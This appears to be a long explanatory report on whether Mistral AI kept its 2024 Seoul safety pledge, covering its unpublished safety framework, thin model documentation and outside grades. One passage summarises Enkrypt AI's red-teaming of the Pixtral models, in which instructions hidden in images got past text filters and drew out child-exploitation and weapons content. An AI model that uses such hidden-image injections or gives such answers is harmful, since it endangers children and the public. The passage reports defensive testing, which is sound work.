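# Mistral AI's safety documentation after its 2024 Seoul pledge

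## What Mistral promised in Seoul

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in April 2023, and it became known for releasing open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in *Mistral*, a profile for *Time*, that the company "has made openness a business strategy" while many leading rivals retreated from it. Investors valued Mistral at about €21 billion in September 2026, Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

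In May 2024 Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by AI developers. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, a company-wide document on how they would handle the most severe risks of their models, before a summit in Paris the following February. Mistral had not published one by the end of the summit, and it went on to release new models with little or no published safety documentation. This raises the questions of whether Mistral ever published the promised framework and whether it published safety reports on its individual models, a type of document the pledge does not mention by name. The answers to both depend on the pledge's wording.

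### The eight commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government added more signatories to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Its announcement of the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes statements from people at thirteen of the sixteen companies but none from Mistral, Naver or Samsung, so the launch material doesn't include Mistral's own explanation of what it understood it was signing.

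AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in an archive of AI policy documents, is short. It has an opening paragraph containing the promise of a framework, a paragraph on best practices, eight numbered clauses and a few footnotes.

Clauses I to IV are the core of the pledge. Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. Under clause II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be considered intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close its models come to them. It explains how it chose the thresholds and gives specific examples of what would cross them. A footnote lets each company choose what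 to measure, such as capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards, provided that someone can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Clause III covers keeping risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by securing unreleased weights. Clause IV covers what the company does if those measures fail. It proceeds only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and in the extreme it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Clauses V and VI are more administrative, committing the company to keep investing in this work and to give named people the responsibility and resources to do it.

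The companies set their own risk thresholds. Clause II calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments, but only "as appropriate", and no clause sets a minimum standard. A signatory could choose a very permissive threshold and arguably still comply with the wording of the pledge, as long as it published the threshold and its reasons for choosing it.

The pledge doesn't exempt open-weight models or set separate rules for them, which is awkward for a company like Mistral. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can add a filter later or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do either to their copies. The pledge's security measures for weights cover only unreleased ones, so for open models it relies mostly on the assessment before release.

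Clause VII, on transparency, commits companies to tell the public how they are implementing clauses I to VI. They may withhold information that would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". The first exception is easy to defend, since a full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to do the same. The second is looser, because the company itself judges what is disproportionate. It should still share whatever it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, which for Paris-based Mistral is France's. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considers clauses I and VII together to ask what should be public and what only trusted actors should see. Outsiders cannot see private disclosures, so Mistral could publish nothing and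 still be telling the French government a great deal. That would not fulfil its promise to publish.

Finally, under clause VIII, companies agree to explain how, "if at all", outside parties such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks, judging the framework and checking that the company follows it. A company that gave outsiders no role could therefore comply by saying so.

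### Whose models count as frontier AI

All eight clauses apply only to frontier AI. A footnote defines it as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many kinds of tasks and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models.

Read strictly, that definition covers very few models. A model slightly weaker than the best one on the market would fall outside it, and Mistral could argue that the pledge never applied to anything it released. Other definitions are broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

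The strict reading seems a weak account of what the signatories meant. Under it, the pledge would have applied little or not at all to Samsung, IBM, Naver and several others on the day they signed, yet the text records no reservation by any of them. Mistral's marketing also counts against the strict reading. Its website gives the company's mission as making "frontier AI open to all" and lists "frontier models" among its products. This does not establish that a given model matched the best of its day, but a company that sells its models as frontier AI cannot easily argue that they are not.

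Under any plausible reading of the footnote, the pledge does not cover Mistral's models with a few billion parameters or its tools for single jobs, such as transcribing speech or reading scanned pages. The launches worth testing against the pledge are those of its large general-purpose models.

### Framework, system card and model card

Three kinds of document come up in arguments about Mistral, and people often use their names loosely.

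A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model nears that level. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published versions before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Frameworks vary considerably. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine include capability thresholds and nine include conditions for halting a deployment.

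A system card describes one model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards applied. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 is a full example. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), it includes red-teaming (attempts to make the model do harm) by several outside organisations, biological risk assessments, cybersecurity stress tests and evaluations for deception. The word "system" reflects an argument, which *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces to Meta, that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a description of the model alone misses part of it.

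A model card is shorter, and the idea is older, dating from 2018. It typically gives a model's size, licence, intended uses and benchmark scores, and may contain nothing on safety. For Mistral 7B, the company's first model, released in September 2023, these details would be its 7.3 billion parameters, the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, scores against Meta's Llama 2, and a warning that the chat version was a demonstration with no built-in moderation. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories present more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for open models, on which developers would record, among other things, whether they did any safety-specific tuning and whether they used red-team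 findings in training.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers often use the older name, "model card", for what is really a system card. The label is therefore a poor guide, and a document should be judged by whether it contains safety tests and results.

The framework is the only one of the three named in the pledge. In the opening paragraph, the signatories promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" to show how they have met their commitments. Clause VII contains exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy, but the opening promise has none. The natural reading is that a company may leave sensitive details out of its framework but may not cite sensitivity as a reason not to publish one. Companies may let their approaches "evolve" if they publicly announce the change and give their reasons.

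The pledge covers system cards only indirectly. Clause VII calls for public transparency about implementation, which includes the risk assessments in clause I. Companies usually report those assessments in a system card, but a blog post or yearly report could also serve. A company that publishes no system card therefore hasn't broken the pledge by that fact alone, but one that gives no public account of how it assessed a frontier model comes much closer to breaking it, subject to the two exceptions.

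In the best-practices paragraph, the signatories affirm that they will publicly report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is closer to a model card. They also commit there to internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats, but they don't separately promise to publish the results.

| Document | Covers | Basis in the pledge | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
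| Safety framework | The whole company | Opening paragraph, by name; contents in clauses I to VI | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 |
| System card | One model | Not named; clause VII, with its two exceptions | No date |
| Model card | One model | Not named; best-practices paragraph | No date |

### A promise without an enforcer

The pledge is voluntary. It creates no body to check compliance, sets no schedule of reports and imposes no penalty, so a company that ignores it answers only to public opinion. Several people who welcomed it said at the time that it would need support. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, said in the UK government's announcement that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements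 "speak for themselves" and gave no date. Computer Weekly's article, *AI Seoul Summit*, also reported that four large developers had agreed at the previous summit to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to models before release, but that by late April 2024, according to Politico, three had yet to do so.

The UK government followed up by arranging a conference in San Francisco for 21 and 22 November 2024, where developers were to set out details of their frameworks ahead of the Paris summit. Binding rules, including the EU's, came later and only in a few places. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary.

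That leaves the checking to outside readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague to show whether a company had kept them. It is much easier to check whether a company has published a framework at all. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral among the signatories that had not yet done so.

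### Which launches the deadline reaches

The signatories wrote "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" without giving a date. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates the summit to 10 and 11 February 2025, so the sensible deadline is the opening day, which gave Mistral a little under nine months.

Only models released after the framework deadline of 10 February 2025 could launch with the framework overdue. Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) and Mistral Small 3, released eleven days before the summit, came out before the deadline. Medium 3 and the Magistral reasoning models (May and June 2025), Large 3 (December 2025) and Large 4 (October 2026) came out after it.

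Mistral owed a single framework, so it missed one deadline, however many models it released afterwards. Each frontier model launched after the deadline without a framework adds a separate problem, because outsiders cannot compare the model with unpublished thresholds. Publishing the framework late would fix that problem for later models.

Parts of the pledge also apply to the earlier launches. The promises to assess risks before deployment, red-team models and publicly report capabilities and limitations had no start date, and would ordinarily be read as applying from the day of signature. They are the relevant standard for Large 2, released nine weeks after Seoul, if it counts as frontier AI.

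## What Mistral published with Large 2, Medium 3, Magistral and Large 3

The material Mistral released with these models is mostly about performance. It includes benchmark scores, prices, licences and, for Magistral, a detailed account of the training, but very little on whether anyone tested the models for serious harm. Large 3 is the hardest to judge, because Mistral put its technical documentation in a separate file, and the outside groups that have described that file were looking at training data.

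### Large 2

Mistral released Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, on 24 July 2024. Anyone could download the weights, but the licence allowed only research and non-commercial use. Businesses could pay to use the model through Mistral's service. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2* that the model was the second open-weight model of GPT-4's class in two days, after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

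Mistral claimed that Large 2 performed on a par with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, rates it slightly lower. Its page *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* gives the model 126 on an index of overall capability, compared with 128 for OpenAI's May 2024 model and 130 for Anthropic's June 2024 model. Large 2 ranked fourth of the 68 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. It falls just short of the frontier on the strictest reading of the pledge, but would count as a frontier model on most looser readings.

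In the passages of the launch post that Willison quotes, Mistral describes training the model to "hallucinate" less (produce fewer plausible but false statements) and to admit when it lacks the information to answer. This is useful to customers, but it has no bearing on whether the model would help someone write malware or make a weapon. The passages also give no measured error rate. *Mistral Large 2.0*, the model's page in Mistral's documentation, lists its size, licence, memory needs and context length (how much text it can handle at once), but no safety results.

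Microsoft also offered Large 2 through its Azure cloud service, whose catalogue has a standard form for each model. In Microsoft's *Mistral Large (2407)*, the entry under "Safety evaluations" is "The provider has not supplied this information." The same sentence appears under known limitations, key use cases and acceptable use policy. The only safety technique listed is Azure's own content filter, which by default screens users' prompts and the model's responses.

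That filter doesn't cover downloaded copies. Willison found that Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, already offered a 69-gigabyte compressed version.

The blank safety field doesn't show that Mistral had published no safety information, because the fields for benchmark results are also blank and Mistral had certainly published those. The form records what Mistral gave Microsoft, which may be less than it had made public elsewhere. Microsoft last updated the entry in August 2025, after Mistral had retired the model from its own service, so possibly nobody saw a reason to complete the form for an old model. Still, Mistral had affirmed in Seoul that it would publicly report limitations and inappropriate uses, and a business choosing a model on Azure would have found neither in the catalogue.

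### Medium 3

Medium 3 came out on 7 May 2025, almost three months after the deadline for the framework. Mistral kept the weights closed and did not disclose the model's size. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Medium is the new large* that customers could run the model on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs (the processors that run AI models). He put the price of input text at $0.40 per million tokens (word fragments), when GPT-4o cost $2.50.

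The launch post describes Medium 3 as "frontier-class". Two outside documents reproduce much of the post. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* repeats its tables of results, and the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) quotes it while checking, item by item, what Mistral had disclosed about the model.

The post reports performance in detail, comparing fourteen of Medium 3's benchmark scores with those of five rival models in coding, mathematics, science, long documents and images. Medium 3 trailed in some of these comparisons. It scored 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7%. Mistral also reported human evaluations by a third party. On coding tasks, the evaluators preferred Medium 3 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick about 82% of the time, were evenly split between Medium 3 and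 GPT-4o, and preferred Claude Sonnet 3.7 over Medium 3 in 60% of comparisons.

On safety, Stanford CRFM found no information about any of the following:

- evaluations of the model's risks
- outside parties that tested it before release
- contractors that Mistral hired to evaluate risks
- the measured effect of any safety training
- risk thresholds

The criteria were lenient in that a developer could get credit on several of these items by saying what it did not do, for instance that no outsider had tested the model or that it used no explicit thresholds. Stanford CRFM found no such statement from Mistral. The missing thresholds belong in the overdue framework, and the missing test results would have appeared in a system card. Mistral may well have run safety tests on Medium 3 without publishing the results, and the Stanford findings do not rule that out.

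Stanford CRFM's reviewers did find some related material. Mistral offers customers a separate moderation model that flags harmful text in nine categories, including hate and illegal activities. The reviewers did not accept those categories as a list of the risks Mistral had considered when developing Medium 3, which seems right, since a filter that customers can add is not a test of the underlying model. Mistral has also committed to stress-testing its models throughout development for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, but it describes no particular mitigations. Its terms of service treat model weights as highly confidential and mention watermarking. The reviewers accepted this as disclosure of how Mistral guards against theft, which is relevant to clause III of the pledge.

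The other pages about Medium 3 have no safety results. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Medium 3*, lists features and the context length. NVIDIA's overview gives the training data as "Undisclosed" and ends with a general paragraph in which NVIDIA asks developers to make sure the model suits their industry and to deal with unforeseen misuse themselves.

### Magistral

On 10 June 2025, Mistral released Magistral, its first reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Magistral Small has 24 billion parameters and open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral built the stronger version, Magistral Medium, on Medium 3 and did not release its weights.

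The launch post, Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), pitches the model to lawyers, banks, hospitals and governments. Mistral argues that users can trace every conclusion back through its logical steps, which provides "auditability for high-stakes environments". This is the post's closest thing to a safety claim, and it depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answer. Neither the post nor the technical paper reports a test of that.

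The *Magistral* paper (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is by far the most informative document published with any of the four launches. It explains how Mistral trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The team started with about 700,000 mathematics problems, kept 38,000 of suitable difficulty, and added 35,000 coding problems.

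Rastogi and colleagues also give the scoring rules in full. An attempt earned 0.1 for following the required format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. It lost up to 0.1 for running too long and gained 0.1 if the problem, the working and the answer were all in the same language.

Magistral Medium solved 73.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 26.8% for Medium 3. The paper also covers experiments that failed. In one, giving partial credit for code that passed only some of its tests made training faster but the final model slightly worse.

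None of the scoring rules concerns harm. That is unsurprising for training on mathematics and code, but such training can also change other behaviour unintentionally. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model statistically close to its starting version. The Magistral team removed this penalty because the model moved far from that version anyway and the penalty used computing power.

The team checked whether the model had kept its other abilities after training. Its score for using external tools rose from 87.2 to 87.4 and its score for following instructions rose from 86.8 to 87.4. It also improved on several tests involving images. The paper reports no safety results, not even a comparison of how often the model refused harmful requests before and after training, which would have fitted easily alongside these figures.

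The omission matters more because Magistral Medium scored 70.8% on GPQA, a test of biology, chemistry and physics questions, up from 59.6% for Medium 3. An improvement like this would normally call for a fresh risk assessment under clause I of the pledge, even though a better science score doesn't make a model dangerous. The Magistral documents do not mention such an assessment.

### Large 3

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, and Mistral called it its most capable model to date. Mistral AI's launch post, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), claims parity with the best open-weight models of its type on general prompts. It also reports that Large 3 ranked second among open models that don't do extended reasoning, and sixth among all open models, on LMArena, a leaderboard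 based on users' votes between rival answers. These claims are narrower than those for Large 2, which Mistral compared directly with the leading closed models, although the post also promises "closed-source-level results".

The post has several paragraphs on the chips and software that run the model efficiently. It contains no safety results and does not discuss severe risks or safeguards. It links to a research paper on Ministral 3, a set of much smaller models that Mistral released the same day. It refers customers to the company's AI Governance Hub for technical documentation.

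Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, the hub's brief page for the model, gives the release date and status of two versions, describes both as a "General Purpose AI Model", and offers a compressed file of documentation to download.

Part of that file became public within a week. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece on the EU's disclosure rules for training data, quotes the file's passage on how Mistral trained the model. In it, Mistral lists public information from the internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data and users' exchanges with its products, such as the chatbot Le Chat. Open Future considered this far less than the EU's AI Act requires. It was still more than Mistral disclosed for Medium 3, when a help page quoted by Stanford CRFM said the company did not "communicate on our training datasets".

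Mistral has since published a fuller summary of Large 3's training data, which appears in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of such summaries. *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), the lab's notes on a smaller model from the same launch, gives an idea of the format. The smaller model's summary mostly follows the EU template's structure but leaves out the list of websites that Mistral's crawlers visited and the full list of large public datasets. Mistral last updated that summary on 31 July 2026, two days before EU enforcement began.

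Open Future and the AI Accountability Lab were studying training data and had no particular reason to look for safety tests, so their accounts don't show whether the Large 3 file contains any. If it does, Mistral included them in a download for customers but not in the announcement that most people would read.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no paper, preprint or datasheet for the model, and described its model card as mainly information on how to run it. The entry has some errors, since its model card link leads to a different company's model and the passage quoted by Open Future contradicts its report that there is no information on training data. Its finding of no paper is easier to trust, because the only paper the launch post links to is the one on Ministral 3.

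| Model | Released | Size and weights | Main documents | Safety test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 123 billion; open for research use | Launch post, documentation page | None on the documentation page; Azure field blank |
| Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Size undisclosed; closed | Launch post, documentation page | Stanford CRFM found none |
| Magistral | 10 June 2025 | Small: 24 billion, open; Medium: closed | Launch post, technical paper | None in either |
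| Large 3 | 2 December 2025 | 675 billion; open | Launch post, model card, documentation file | None in the launch post |

### Medium 3 compared with GPT-5

For Medium 3, Stanford CRFM found no named outside tester and no risk evaluation of any kind. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three months after Medium 3, with a system card that, as *AI Transparency Atlas* noted, covers outside red-teaming and tests for severe risks. Readers can argue that OpenAI's tests were too easy or too few to support its conclusions, but Mistral published no results for Medium 3 that they could challenge in this way.

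OpenAI and Mistral differ mainly in what they published about safety, and much less in what they disclosed about training data. Open Future quotes a one-sentence description of training data from the GPT-5 system card, which mentions public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Open Future judged this description to be as inadequate as Mistral's passage on Large 3.

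Fewer tests may have been reasonable for Medium 3 than for GPT-5, which was a more powerful model from a much larger company, OpenAI. But how many would have been enough depends on which risks Mistral considered intolerable and how close it thought Medium 3 came to them, and it had not published the framework that would have explained either. A basic safety report would not have needed OpenAI's resources. A few pages listing the tests and their results would have taken much less work than the Magistral paper, which Mistral published five weeks later.

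## How trackers and outside testers judged Mistral

By June 2026, no outside group that had looked for a Mistral safety framework had found one. Reviewers who scored the company's openness mostly gave it low marks. Tests of its models' behavior are harder to interpret because the results range from good to very bad.

### Trackers of the Seoul pledge

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The project gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade based on the quality of its written commitments and, where there was evidence, how well it had carried them out. The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one opinionated view.

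In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides the same sixteen companies into six that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short.

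The press release doesn't give Mistral's letter grade, but it was very likely an F. The six F grades probably went to the six companies that fell short, and a signatory with no framework would be hard to place in any other group. The figure of ten covers quite different failures. Meta had published a framework that the Midas Project considered incomplete, while Mistral had published none.

METR's list is less subjective because it mainly records whether a framework exists. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the pledge's twenty signatories. It listed six that had agreed to publish one but had not yet done so: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It described the other two separately, noting that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its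 devices.

Besides giants such as Google and Microsoft, the twelve included Cohere, a Canadian company that, like Mistral, sells language models mainly to businesses, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding tools. This makes it hard to argue that writing a framework was beyond a company of Mistral's size. METR had also drafted example frameworks, including one for "pre-frontier" AI that Mistral could have started from even if it believed its models were behind the frontier.

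The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and that its safety framework "is not published". Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has the same entry. The index and METR's older list both contradict some machine-written wiki pages, which state that Mistral did publish a framework.

### Ratings of risk management

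SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded Mistral and five other companies on how they red-teamed their models, identified the threats those models posed, and reduced the risks. Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported the results for TIME in October 2024. SaferAI rated Mistral, Meta and xAI "very weak", with xAI last at 0 out of 5. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Anthropic scored highest. Mistral's framework wasn't due for another four months, so its rating can't have been a penalty for missing the deadline.

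SaferAI then changed what it measured. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), its July 2025 round scored only published frameworks, giving 0% for a criterion that a framework didn't mention and 100% for exemplary measures. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also left out companies that had not published a framework.

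Mistral had no published framework to score under this method. The change makes sense for studying the quality of frameworks, but it also means a company can avoid a low public score by publishing no framework. Mistral's absence from these rankings is therefore not neutral, because it reflects the lack of a framework to assess.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded Mistral in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts assigned grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Mistral came last with 0.33, just below DeepSeek's 0.47. Anthropic came first with 2.66.

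| Area | Mistral | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | F | D- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | F | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D- | D | B+ |

The safety frameworks grade relates most directly to the pledge. Since Mistral had no framework, the institute's staff filled parts of its column with passages from the Seoul commitments, noting that these were "just for reference". They marked other entries "not applicable", including the one on how the company models risks. The institute recommended that Mistral publish a full framework.

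Z.ai is probably the fairest comparison, because it also signed the Seoul pledge and failed to publish. It got a slightly better grade for frameworks, which the institute attributes to Z.ai's dedicated safety team.

The risk assessment grade is more relevant to system cards because it covers tests a company has carried out on its flagship model, such as dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release. The institute placed Mistral among the companies that offered "little to no substance to assess". This makes it less likely that the documentation file for Large 3 contains severe-risk tests, although the institute's staff could have missed a download intended mainly for customers.

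Mistral's exact rank deserves much less weight because the gap between Mistral and DeepSeek is small and the reviewers could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit. Some indicators also have little to do with safety practice. One is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a policy that a careful developer could reject. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek as the four companies that didn't respond.

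The survey gave Mistral a chance to describe work it had not made public. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. An F for risk assessment is therefore good evidence that Mistral published very little, but weaker evidence that it tested very little.

### Scores for transparency

Stanford CRFM reviewed Medium 3 for its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety. Reviewers award a point for each item a company discloses adequately. Mistral scored zero on all of the first 26 items, which concern training data, computing power, hardware and energy use.

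Some of these points would have taken little effort to earn. A company could give the amount of computing power to one significant figure, or name the cloud provider that supplied it. It could get the point on the pay and working conditions of the people who produced its data by disclosing that it didn't know them.

In a few cases Mistral had published something close to what the reviewers wanted. It described the software that visits web pages when a chatbot user asks a question, but not any crawler that collects training data. Its terms of service explain when it may train on customers' data, such as when people on certain subscriptions have not opted out. The reviewers decided this didn't directly answer their question about the data used to train Medium 3. That seems a little strict for the item on notifying users, since one of their own example answers for it relies on a link to a privacy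 policy.

On the help page where it declines to discuss its training data, Mistral also lists "the training logic for models" among the assets it keeps proprietary, even for its open models. This commercial choice doesn't conflict with the Seoul pledge, which has no clause on disclosing training data. The zeros on these 26 items therefore have little bearing on whether Mistral kept the pledge. The missing risk evaluations and thresholds, which Stanford CRFM recorded elsewhere in the same review, matter much more.

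Mistral did better in a narrower assessment eight months later. On 4 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab evaluated the training data summary for Ministral 3 3B, one of the small models released alongside Large 3. It gave the summary a C for both transparency (57.93%) and usefulness (58.93%).

The marks varied widely between sections. Mistral got 100% for transparency on how it processed the data, but about 49% on public datasets and 40% on material collected from websites. The section on synthetic and other data scored zero for usefulness. The lab gave the whole summary full marks for consistency, because Mistral's answers didn't contradict each other, but only 47% for completeness, because many answers were missing or lacked detail.

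These marks can't be compared directly with the Stanford zeros, since the two groups assessed different models and asked different questions. The lab found the summary largely identical to those for the other Ministral 3 models, so those would probably get similar grades. Still, Mistral had gone from declining to discuss its training data to publishing a middling summary of it, probably because EU law now required one.

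### Tests of the models' behaviour

Mistral missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and safer model behaviour wouldn't have changed that. It could have met the deadline by publishing its thresholds and its plans for staying below them, even if its models had complied with every harmful request. Behavioural tests are more relevant to clauses I and III of the pledge, which cover assessing foreseeable misuse and keeping risks within limits. They can also show what a good system card would have needed to report.

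Mistral's best result comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Its prompts cover twelve hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and weapons capable of mass harm. MLCommons measures how often a system gives an unacceptable response and compares that rate with a reference based on two of the safest small open-weight models.

MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports an overall rating of "Very Good" on the French version of the test. This is the second-highest of five grades and means the system gave fewer than half as many unacceptable responses as the reference. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* reports the same overall rating for an older model on the English version.

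The grade is less reassuring than it sounds, because a system could give unacceptable answers to about one weapons prompt in seven and still earn "Very Good" in that category, where the French test sets the cutoff at 15.1% of responses. The overall rating combines all twelve hazards, so it doesn't show how close Mistral's system came to that cutoff.

MLCommons tested the 24.11 version of the model together with a moderation filter on its output. The rating applies to that combination, and downloaded copies, which may be run without the filter, could do worse. Testing the same model with and without the filter would show how much of the good result came from the model itself.

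MLCommons cautions that a good result on its benchmark means only that the testers found no critical weakness, not that a system is safe. The prompts represent users with little or moderate knowledge, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would help an expert with a dangerous project. A safety framework focused on severe risks would need to cover expert users too.

The Future of Life Institute used other benchmarks, two of them from Stanford, and found that Mistral and DeepSeek performed significantly worse than the other companies. It recommended that Mistral improve its "weak safety benchmark performance". This doesn't necessarily contradict AILuminate, because MLCommons compared an earlier Mistral model with small open models, while the Future of Life Institute compared Mistral with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral could be safer than the small models and still well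 behind the leaders.

Enkrypt AI published far more alarming figures in *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming safety* (2025) on 8 May, the day after Mistral launched Medium 3. The company had tested two older Mistral models that accept both images and text, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. It reported that they were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

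Enkrypt AI attributed the failures to instructions hidden in image files, which can get past filters that check only the written prompt. AILuminate tests only text, so a model could do well there and still be vulnerable to this attack. Davies (2025) reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that the test used 500 specially designed prompts. Both Pixtral models gave detailed answers to one that asked for help persuading a minor to meet for sex. Pixtral Large added that the information was for educational and preventive purposes, but this disclaimer would have done little to make the answer less useful to an abuser.

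The headline ratios warrant caution. Enkrypt AI sells software that detects and blocks harmful AI behaviour, and its recommendations include guardrails, automated stress testing and real-time monitoring, which are similar to its own products. The press release says that any model handling images can have such weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why the report focused on Mistral's. It also omits the underlying failure rates. A sixtyfold difference could mean 6% against 0.1%, or 60% against 1%, which would call for very different responses.

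A commercial motive might affect which models a firm chooses to test and how it presents the numbers, but the answers that Davies quotes are bad however one interprets them. Enkrypt AI also recommended that developers publish "model risk cards" describing known vulnerabilities, which would provide some of the information found in a system card.

Mistral didn't dispute the findings in its reply to Davies. A spokesperson said the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", would examine the report in detail, and was partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, on red-teaming for this kind of material. But Thorn said it was not currently working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral had signed up to Thorn's child safety commitments the year before.

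## Mistral's own account and the release of Large 4

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has spoken about AI safety many times, but his main public arguments are about American competitors, regulation and customers' freedom to use AI as they choose, rather than the Seoul pledge. These arguments suggest why Mistral might see little value in a company-wide document on severe risks. Mistral has still published some safety material, including test results for Large 4, and EU rules may have led it to write more that is not public.

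### Who should be responsible for safety

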